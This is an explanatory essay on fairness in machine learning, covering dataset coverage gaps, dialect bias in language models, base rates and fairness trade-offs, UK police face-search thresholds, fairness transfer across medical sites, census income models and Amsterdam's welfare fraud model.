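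Part of the income gap comes from the labels. Dollar Street labels a straw mat "bed" and a clay pot "refrigerator" if the household uses them that way. A model that calls the first object a mat is marked wrong, though most people would agree with it. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) estimate that the label and the object don't match in 38% of cases. They replaced each label with a description of what the object is for, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", and measured how many of the right photos CLIP found. The gap between high-income and low-income homes shrank by a median of 6 points, and by 11 points for the newer model SigLIP 2.

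With the descriptions, however, CLIP found fewer of the right photos overall, partly because it focused on single words. For "object that cleans dishes", it returned pictures of dishes. Combining the name with the description worked better, improving results for poorer homes with only a small loss for richer ones. This change requires no retraining, so it is worth trying before collecting more photos.

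It can't help much if the model's training data contains very few examples of the object. Nwatu and colleagues searched the category lists of seven well-known image datasets for the 100 rarest objects in their collection, such as the calabash. ImageNet had 8 of them, the much larger Open Images had 61, and 34 were in none of the seven. Some of those 34 may appear under other names, but a developer who tests only with these lists would not find out whether a model recognizes most of the rest.

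### How thin coverage affects language models

Language models have the same problem with rare facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models often give fluent but false answers about rare topics instead of expressing uncertainty. The problem can build up over several stages of model development for speakers of less common languages or dialects.

In Wang and colleagues' web data, 35.4% of the examples were in English and 8.8% in Japanese. Seven languages that were less common in the data, including Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, together made up 0.8%, although hundreds of millions of people speak Hindi alone. Māori made up 0.001%, which is about a million examples out of 100 billion but only 10,000 out of a billion. The less common languages therefore gained more from the largest dataset than the common ones did. Giving each of them a 1% share of training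 improved their results further but slightly worsened results for the common languages. For Māori, this means showing the model the same examples about 1,000 times as often, which can't add facts that aren't online.

The next stage is tokenization. A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and developers usually choose the pieces that let them represent their training text in the fewest tokens. Common English words become single tokens, while words in a rare language break into many fragments. Petrov and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. If a language needs three times as many tokens, a user who pays by the token pays three times as much for the same request, and a model with a fixed input limit can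 read only a third as much of a document.

Developers then filter the text to remove spam and offensive material. The web dataset C4 excluded every page that contained a word from a banned list. Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, estimated that this removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Filtering image data for quality can have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues used an existing CLIP model to select the 5 billion best-matched English image-text pairs. Compared with training on 5 billion randomly chosen English pairs, training on these improved results on Western benchmarks but worsened results on cultural diversity. The CLIP filter was itself trained on web data, so it was probably worse at recognizing matches for things that were rare in that data.

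The last stage is human feedback. Raters compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, and more than 96% of the data were in English. Raters who don't read Telugu can't tell whether an answer in Telugu is wrong or rude. Even within one language, a small group may mark an unfamiliar dialect or custom as a mistake, and training then builds that judgment into the model everyone uses. More web text doesn't fix this, because the raters still choose which of the model's possible answers to reward.

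### Prejudice against dialects

A model can understand a dialect well and still treat its speakers unfairly. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave five language models short texts in African American English and in Standardized American English and asked about the writer without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standardized American English. For defendants convicted of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used Standardized American English.

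Larger models were better at processing African American English and expressed less open prejudice when asked about Black people directly, but their hidden prejudice was stronger. Human feedback also reduced open prejudice without removing the prejudice linked to dialect. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the reported percentages don't describe current systems. The method is still useful for testing them, because a developer who asks only direct questions about race could miss the hidden prejudice.

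Wang and colleagues found that scale doesn't remove gender associations either. Their models labeled random ImageNet pictures "male" rather than "female" about 85% of the time, and going from 10 billion to 100 billion training examples made no consistent difference. It also didn't weaken the association between women and jobs such as secretary. This makes sense, because a larger sample of the same web contains the same associations.

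Speech recognition systems also have to handle differences in accent. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. A gap remained when speakers from both groups said the same phrases, which points to pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar as the cause. Those systems are now outdated, but the result suggests that training on recordings of more Black speakers could have helped them, while more written text in African American English would probably have done little.

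## How thresholds and base rates change the errors of an unchanged model

A model's errors can change even if nobody retrains it. Suppose a model detects 90% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity, or true positive rate) and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 450 sick patients and 50 healthy ones, so 90% of its flags are right. A public screening program then uses it on 1,000 people, of whom 70 have the disease. It flags 63 sick people and 93 healthy ones, so about 40% of its flags are right.

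| Base rate | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged people who have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 7% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |

The model's overall accuracy is 90% in every row, so a buyer who sees only that figure gets no warning. The 40% may be good enough if a flag leads to a cheap blood test, but not if it leads to surgery.

The table assumes that only the base rate changes, but other things often change too. Patients at a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so the model's sensitivity may also fall when it is used in a screening program instead.

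The calculation is shorter with odds. If p is the base rate, the odds of having the disease are p/(1 − p). A flag multiplies these odds by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, which is 9 here. In the clinic, the odds rise from 1 to 9, a probability of 90%. In the screening program, they rise from 0.075 to 0.68, a probability of 40%.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The same arithmetic applies when one system judges two groups with different base rates. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used it to show why some fairness measures can't all hold together. Let TPR be the true positive rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the share of flags that are right. The true positives are a fraction p × TPR of the whole group, and the false positives are a fraction (1 − p) × FPR. Among flagged people, the ratio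 of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV, so

(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a system has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a true positive rate (TPR) of 70% in two groups, and the base rate is 10% in the first group and 30% in the second. The false positive rate (FPR) must then be 5.2% in the first group and 20% in the second. A developer could instead make the error rates equal, with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10% in both groups, but the PPV would then be 44% in the first group and 75% in the second. These gaps are small when the base rates are close. With base rates of 10% and 12%, keeping the PPV at 60% and the TPR at 70% in both groups would require FPRs of 5.2% and 6.4%.

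To see where the difference comes from, suppose a calibrated score is either high or low. In both groups, 60% of people with a high score and 5% of people with a low score have the condition. The system flags everyone with a high score.

| | High score | Low score | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 people, base rate 10% | 60 with the condition, 40 without | 50 with, 950 without | 4% | 55% |
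| 1,100 people, base rate 30% | 300 with the condition, 200 without | 30 with, 570 without | 26% | 91% |

The score and the threshold mean the same thing in both groups. But more people in the second group have high scores, including more healthy people, so the system wrongly flags healthy people there more than six times as often as in the first group.

Something similar happened with COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that ProPublica criticized in 2016. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had a new recorded offense within two years. Among defendants whom COMPAS rated as medium or high risk, the figures were 63% and 59%, so its precision was similar for both groups. But its false positive rate was 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for White defendants. Label bias could distort these figures. If officers recorded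 offenses by Black people more readily, the 51% is too high, and the tool's true precision for Black defendants was lower than 63%.

The conflict has two exceptions. Precision and both error rates can be equal across groups if base rates are equal. They can also be equal if the system produces no false positives, because PPV is then 100% and FPR is zero whatever the base rates. Such a system can still miss cases, as long as it misses the same share in each group. An operator can sometimes get close to zero false positives by setting a very high threshold. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for calibrated scores, where the only exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction.

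### What recalibration and separate thresholds can repair

Recalibration adjusts scores that no longer match the real frequency of the condition. If only the base rate has changed, the operator can do this without retraining the model:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose half of the training cases had the disease. In the population with a 7% base rate, an old score of 0.9 becomes 0.40, and an old score of 0.5 becomes 0.07. An operator who wants to flag only people who are more likely than not to have the disease should therefore raise the threshold on the old scores from 0.5 to 0.93.

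The operator can estimate the new base rate from q, the share of people the system flags:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The screening program flags 15.6% of people in the new population. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, the estimated base rate is (0.156 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 7%. This estimate requires no labeled cases from that population, but it is valid only if both rates still hold there. Checking a sample of local cases is safer.

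Recalibrating everyone's scores with the same correction leaves their order unchanged, so the model gets no better at telling sick people from healthy ones. If a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk in one group and a 45% risk in another, correcting each group separately fixes the mismatch, but it doesn't equalize error rates, as the example with high and low scores shows.

Once scores are calibrated, the best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake:

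threshold = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. Two hospitals can reasonably use the same model with different thresholds, for example if one has a long waiting list for follow-up tests.

An operator can also set a different threshold for each group to equalize one error rate. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro showed how to equalize both error rates, if necessary by making some decisions at random. But two people with the same risk may then get different decisions because of their group, which can be illegal. US law bars employers from using different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. And if a model is worse at telling positive cases from negative ones in one group, changing that group's threshold only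 exchanges false positives for misses. Equalizing both error rates then means making the results worse for the better-served group.

### Face searches in the Police National Database

British police have had to choose a threshold for software that searches the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and the software compares it with photographs of people police have detained. It returns the closest matches with a similarity score above the threshold. *Summary* (2025), from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports about 19 million photographs and around 25,000 searches a month. Police at that time used a 2020 version of software from the company Cognitec. Cognitec has since updated the software several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec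 software*.

The Home Office commissioned a facial recognition test from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, which published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory reused photographs that London's Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them in a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The database contained a photograph of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in another 3,914, where any match was therefore a false positive.

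| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, White | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% | 26.8% |

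At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for White people. That ratio is imprecise because the White rate's standard error is as large as the rate itself, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the ratio to about 4 but widens the gap to 39 percentage points. The average for Black people combines very different rates for women and men, and Asian men (5.3% at 0.80) had a much higher rate than Black men.

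The software seems to give pairs of different Black women higher similarity scores than pairs of different White people, so the same threshold produces more false matches for Black women. The test can't show whether a shortage of Black women in the training data caused this, because the laboratory examined only the finished software.

At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. For Black men, who had few false positives at 0.80, the rate was 83%. Raising the threshold replaces a gap in false positives with a smaller gap in misses. These errors harm different people. A false positive can lead police to investigate an innocent person whose photograph is in the database, while a miss means that a suspect may go unidentified.

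Separate thresholds would remove much of the gap in this test. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 for Black women alone would cut their false positive rate from 9.9% to 1.2%, while the rate at which the software finds the right person would fall from 99.4% to 98.0%. But the police would need to identify an unknown person's group from a blurred picture, or rely on the ethnicity in each custody record, and they would need a legal basis for treating groups differently.

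### How the test differs from real searches

The base rate in these searches is the share of people police search for who have a photograph in the database. If the base rate is 50% and the error rates are those at a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman that returns a match includes the right person 91% of the time. If the base rate is only 10%, this falls to 53%. For White women, the figure stays above 99% at both base rates.

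Whom police search for also affects who appears in the results. The National Physical Laboratory calculated that, among false matches at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked candidates and White men 4% if each group was searched for equally often. With searches weighted to match arrest numbers, the shares were 9% and 29%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people in the submitted pictures can matter more than the algorithm's own bias. Black women were still heavily overrepresented, since they accounted for about 1% of those arrests.

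These figures come from a balanced database, whereas the real one is unbalanced and about 100 times larger. At a fixed threshold, each extra photograph is another chance of a false match, so the real false positive rates could be considerably higher. The volunteers' pictures were also better than those police usually have, with faces in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes. The National Physical Laboratory notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

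### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to its own documents. But the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

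The reported figures don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. The laboratory's test suggests a much smaller loss than the fall from 56% to 14%. If searches returned matches 56% of the time at a threshold of 0.80, the test's error rates imply about 51% at 0.90. Even a move from 0.70 to 0.90 would leave 32%. The larger drop may mean that real photographs from street cameras score much lower than the test photographs, so the higher threshold excluded many correct matches. That would support the forces' complaint. It may also mean that a large share of the original matches were false, which would support the higher threshold. Police could have found out by checking a sample of the lost matches.

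The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office did say that, at the setting police use, the software finds a match in over 99% of searches when the person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, that match rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups are large. The Home Office said the problem arises "in a limited set of circumstances".

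The Home Office's main defense is that the software doesn't make decisions. It describes the results as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator compares the faces and passes any match to an investigating officer, who must check it again and look for other evidence. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but it isn't known how many people they questioned because of a false match.

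These safeguards could make a lower threshold reasonable, because a false match that an officer rejects in a minute does little harm. But the laboratory deliberately left human review out of its test, so its results don't show how many false matches officers catch, or whether they catch them equally often for each group. Outside bodies also had little chance to ask about this. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy head of the UK's data protection regulator called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, knew of no case in which the bias had done harm, but called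 this "more by luck than design".

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it on the same volunteers and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). At any threshold from 3052 to 3981 (Idemia uses a different scale from Cognitec), the algorithm found the right person every time and produced no false positives for any group, so all the fairness measures can hold at once.

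Differences between groups appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7727, the new algorithm found the right person in 97.4% of searches for Asian people, 95.2% for White people and 92.5% for Black people. At a threshold of 2010, its overall false positive rate was 5%, and the only statistically significant differences were between age groups. Cognitec's algorithm had large ethnic gaps even at a lower overall rate of 2.7%. The new algorithm therefore seems fairer in itself, not just because of a better threshold.

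The perfect score is weaker evidence about real searches. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so up to about 5% of Black women could be prone to false matches even though the test found no errors among those 60. The photographs of the volunteers, including their custody photographs in the database, were clear, but some real custody photographs are poor. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that inspectors in Scotland found a "sizeable portion" of those taken between 2019 and 2024 unusable for face recognition. With worse images, the scores of true and false matches may overlap, and then no threshold would avoid both kinds of error.

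### The inspection of November 2026

The inspectorate, HMICFRS, published its findings in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's coverage, describes weaknesses in the human checks the Home Office relies on. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did too little to confirm a match before acting on it, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Users also submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should not have been in the database could be falsely matched.

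The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, but it is unclear which algorithm this was. Bot Mutiny's account of the inspection doesn't name it. The Home Office had planned to test the replacement in operation in early 2026, and POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, lists both Cognitec and Idemia as police suppliers that year without linking either to the database. The finding agrees with the earlier laboratory results if the algorithm was Cognitec's. If it was Idemia's, gaps that were absent in the laboratory had appeared in real use, which would be more worrying because the Home Office is relying on the replacement to remove the bias.

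The threshold was probably still low. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a company that sells face recognition software, cites the inspectorate as reporting that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. The rate was 56% before the brief change in 2024 and 14% during it. A different mix of pictures could explain some of the increase.

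The number of searches may also grow. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the same inspectorate had earlier urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search available images before closing any investigation. If the error rates stay the same, more searches will produce more false matches. The base rate could also fall if the additional pictures more often show people who have never been in custody. A larger share of the matches would then be wrong.

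Ben Russell, who leads the police chiefs' work on facial recognition, responded that the police were committed to using it ethically and proportionately. The government plans a new law, and the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body could start by requiring police to publish the threshold they use and the error rates for each group on real camera images, before and after officers review the matches.

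## Whether fairness measured in one place holds in another

The Idemia algorithm's laboratory results may not hold in real police searches, and the same doubt arises whenever a developer measures fairness in one place and someone uses the model in another. The new place may have a different mix of groups, different base rates, different equipment, or staff who label cases differently. A gap between groups opens when these changes affect one group more than another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, break the gap down as follows:

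gap at the new site = gap at home + change in group B's error rate − change in group A's error rate

One model was trained on chest X-rays from Stanford to recognize images with no sign of disease. A false positive here means that the model labels a sick patient's X-ray as clear. At Stanford, the false positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On X-rays from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. Closing the gap at Stanford would have left the gap in Boston almost unchanged.

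Equipment can have a similar effect. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that a model for brain scans performed about equally well across most groups of patients. The main exceptions were differences between makes of scanner on two types of scan. Siemens made most of the scanners used to collect the training data. The paper attributes these gaps to realistic variation in the data rather than a failure of the model, but they could still affect patients whose hospitals use other makes. If hospitals that serve poorer areas tend to use those makes, the model's performance would also differ between richer and poorer patients.

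### Which changes a correction can absorb

A developer can correct a fairness gap by reweighting the training data, changing the training method or adjusting thresholds. Whether the correction still works at a new site depends on what differs there. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, analyze this with causal graphs, in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another. For diagnosis from a photograph, the graph is

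group → condition → image, and group → image

A patient's age affects which skin conditions they are likely to have and how their skin looks. A new site may have older patients (a change in group), more eczema among patients of the same age (a change in condition), or a camera that makes the same eczema look different (a change in image).

Equal flagging rates at one site will also hold at another if each group's images are distributed the same way at both. For equal error rates to hold, it is enough that images are distributed the same way at both sites among people who share both a group and a condition. The table applies these rules to a fixed model and threshold and adds a row for labeling.

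| What differs at the new site | Equal flagging rates | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each group | Carry over | Carry over |
| Base rate within a group | Can fail | Carry over |
| Equipment | Can fail | Can fail |
| How staff label cases | Carry over | Can fail |

Suppose a model detects 80% of sick people and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people in both group A and group B. If 10% of each group is sick, the model flags 17% of each group. At a site where 30% of group B is sick, it flags 31% of group B and still 17% of group A, although its error rates haven't changed.

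These rules cover only recorded groups, so a correction for sex can fail if the women at the new site are older and age was not recorded. They also apply only when the condition affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray. When a model predicts a future event from its causes, the inputs affect the outcome instead, and different rules apply.

A gap between groups at the new site also doesn't prove that a better model was possible. Pfohl and colleagues argue that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will usually have gaps, because some groups' cases are harder to predict. This difficulty can also differ between sites.

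### Skin conditions and intensive care

Schrouff and colleagues tested two medical models under more than one of these changes at once. The first model classified photographs of skin into 26 common conditions and an "other" category. They trained it on 12,024 cases from a service that diagnoses patients remotely at 17 sites in two US states. They then tested it on other cases from that service, 1,843 cases from Colombia, and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. The table shows how often the correct answer was among the model's top three predictions.

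| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The largest gap between age groups was about 1 point in the United States, 13 in Colombia and 21 in Australia and New Zealand. An auditor who saw only the American results would have called the model fair by age. But the gap between women and men stayed at about 1 point in Colombia, so a model's fairness can hold across countries for one trait but not for another.

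To find out what had changed, the researchers tested whether each variable differed between the sites after reweighting the cases so that everything that affects that variable was equally common at both. In Colombia, all three parts of the graph had changed. Patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even among people of the same age and sex, and the images differed. For example, cases of one common benign growth in older women had a median of five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. The Australian and American labels also came from different procedures, since biopsies had confirmed some of the Australian diagnoses.

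The second model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days, using records from a Boston hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units and tested it on cardiac units. Overall accuracy was 78.6% in the general units and 79.7% in the cardiac units, so checking overall accuracy would not have revealed a problem. Accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points in both. They then adjusted the predictions to equalize error rates across age groups in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap there to 0.8 points but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

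Again, several things had changed, including patients' ages, earlier illnesses and treatments. The likely common cause was the reason for admission, which was not among the model's more than 59,000 features.

The other remedies that Schrouff and colleagues considered also fell short. One method keeps only the inputs whose relationships stay the same across sites, but in the intensive-care case it would have left no usable inputs. Adding the Australian cases to the training data reduced the overall drop in accuracy in Colombia, but the gap between age groups there was still 11.4 points. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) reports a similar problem in intensive care, where adding data from other sources changed performance unevenly across groups. The change for a group was not significantly related to how many of its members the new data contained, how much its share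 grew, or how similar the new source was.

Methods with guarantees usually cover one kind of change at a time, so a developer needs to know which kind to expect. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where people will use the model, and first running it there without acting on its output. Comparing whole sites can hide which patients the model predicts poorly for. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) instead scores each patient at a new hospital by how much they differ from the patients used to build the model. Prediction error rose with this score at every hospital, but more steeply at some. A hospital could use such a score to check whether most high-scoring patients belong to one group.

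### X-ray models that were fairest at home

The skin and intensive-care studies each followed one kind of model. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, so they could check whether the models that were fairest in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. The models covered four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, by race, by sex, and by sex and race together) and six training methods, with different settings and random starting points. The researchers tested them on a combined set of X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

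These sites differed a lot. A collapsed lung appeared in 3.4% of the Boston images, 0.3% of the Spanish images and 28.4% of one collection from Maryland. People aged 80 or over made up 15.1% of the patients in Boston and 0.9% in another Maryland collection.

The corrections worked when models were tested on data from the same source as their training data. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had a 20-point gap in false negative rates between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO, which minimizes the largest group loss, could close this gap with little loss of AUROC. DANN, which trains a model so that a second network can't easily predict the patient's group from the model's features, could do the same.

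Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but this was not consistently true of fairness. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, the correlation was negative, so models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In 3 more it was positive but below 0.5, and in the other 8 it was at least 0.5. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs to −0.50 for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. A fairness test at the original site is therefore informative in many cases, but a developer can't tell in advance which ones.

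Yang and colleagues then compared eight rules for choosing a model using only data from the setting where it was trained. They tested the rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping, and measured how much larger each chosen model's fairness gap was than that of the fairest available model. Choosing the model whose internal representation contained the least information about patients' groups worked better on average than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap in the original setting. Among the training methods, DANN, which is designed to remove this information, did best.

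The result makes sense if models use signs of age or race as shortcuts, since the link between group and disease can change from site to site. But it is less certain than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A comparison of 42 settings can't produce a p-value that small, so the test probably counted 1,000 resamplings of the same settings as independent evidence. Removing information about a patient's group can do harm when the group itself affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

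These results limit what a seller can promise. *One Size Fits None* (2025) proposes that medical models come with a leaflet, like the one in a box of pills, that gives performance for each group, describes the training data and warns about groups that are probably underrepresented. A leaflet would help a hospital notice that the training data included few people like its patients. But the performance figures would come from the seller's test site, so the hospital would still have to check them on its own patients.

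### Income predictions across states and years

Hospitals differ in so many ways that it is hard to know which difference matters. Census data avoid most differences in equipment and labeling because the US Census Bureau asks the same questions everywhere. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) uses census data to build five prediction tasks, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year or has public health insurance. Each task has 255 datasets, one for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018.

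Ding and colleagues wanted to replace UCI Adult, a dataset used in more than 300 papers on fairness. Its data come from a 1994 survey, and models trained on it predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. At the time, 88% of Black Americans earned less than that. A simple model was 91.4% accurate for Black people and 85% accurate overall, mainly because it could predict the lower income for nearly all Black people. When the researchers moved the income cutoff, the size of the fairness gaps and the accuracy lost by correcting them both changed substantially. Conclusions about a correction method can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of cutoff.

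The main experiment tested income models trained on one state in the other states. Accuracy and the gap in flagging rates between racial groups could each rise or fall. When the thresholds were adjusted to equalize the rates in the training state, the gap often returned in other states. For models trained and corrected within a single state, the correction reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and close to 5 in others.

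Time made less difference than location. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their fairness gaps hardly changed, with or without a fairness correction. Ding and colleagues leave the reason open. The population may have changed less over four years of steady economic growth than it differs between states. The result might not hold through a recession or a change in the law.

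If the right correction varies by state, it makes sense to correct each state separately. The table compares this with one national correction. The gap is the percentage of White people the model predicts will earn over $50,000 minus the same percentage for Black people.

| | One national model | Separate state models |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 81.7% accurate, gap 17.7 points | 82.8% accurate, gap 16.9 points |
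| Adjusted thresholds | 79.2% accurate, gap 0.3 points | 80.2% accurate, gap −0.6 points |

The state corrections raised accuracy by one percentage point and produced a similar national gap. The national gap can be small even when individual states have large gaps that cancel each other out, which matters if a state agency uses the model. But separate corrections require data on enough people from every group in every state, and small states may not have it.

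Researchers still use these data to study how models change between places. *ShapShift* (2026) tests a way to trace a change in a model's average prediction to particular subgroups, using 50 random pairs of state-years for each of the five tasks. An agency could use this method to see which residents account for a rise in flags, but it would need other evidence to tell whether the new predictions are right.

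### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The studies above used old records, so nobody's benefits or treatment depended on the results. In 2023 Amsterdam tested a corrected model on people applying for welfare. The correction failed in use, and the case is one of the best documented of its kind because the city disclosed the model and its documentation. The main accounts are *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that ran its own tests, and *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's narrative of the project.

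Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The system, called Smart Check, was meant to take over the first step, reduce the number of investigations and raise the share that were justified. Its model used 15 features, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postal codes. The system flagged applications that the model scored above 0.56.

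The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labeled more than half of them "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The training data therefore came from people already under suspicion. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

As its fairness measure, the city chose the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in the group. It wanted each group to carry the same burden of needless investigations. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

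| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Only the last row favors non-Dutch applicants. Such conflicts between rows are normal when base rates differ. The city also ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The caseworkers' errors, in contrast, affected women and Dutch nationals more often.

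The city then reweighted the training data to weaken the link between nationality and the label. Among cases labeled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases. Suppose the data had equal numbers of Western and non-Western cases, and investigators had labeled 45% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western ones worth investigating. Giving those labeled cases weights of about 1.17 and 0.88 respectively, and adjusting the other cases to keep each group's total weight unchanged, would bring both rates to 52.5%.

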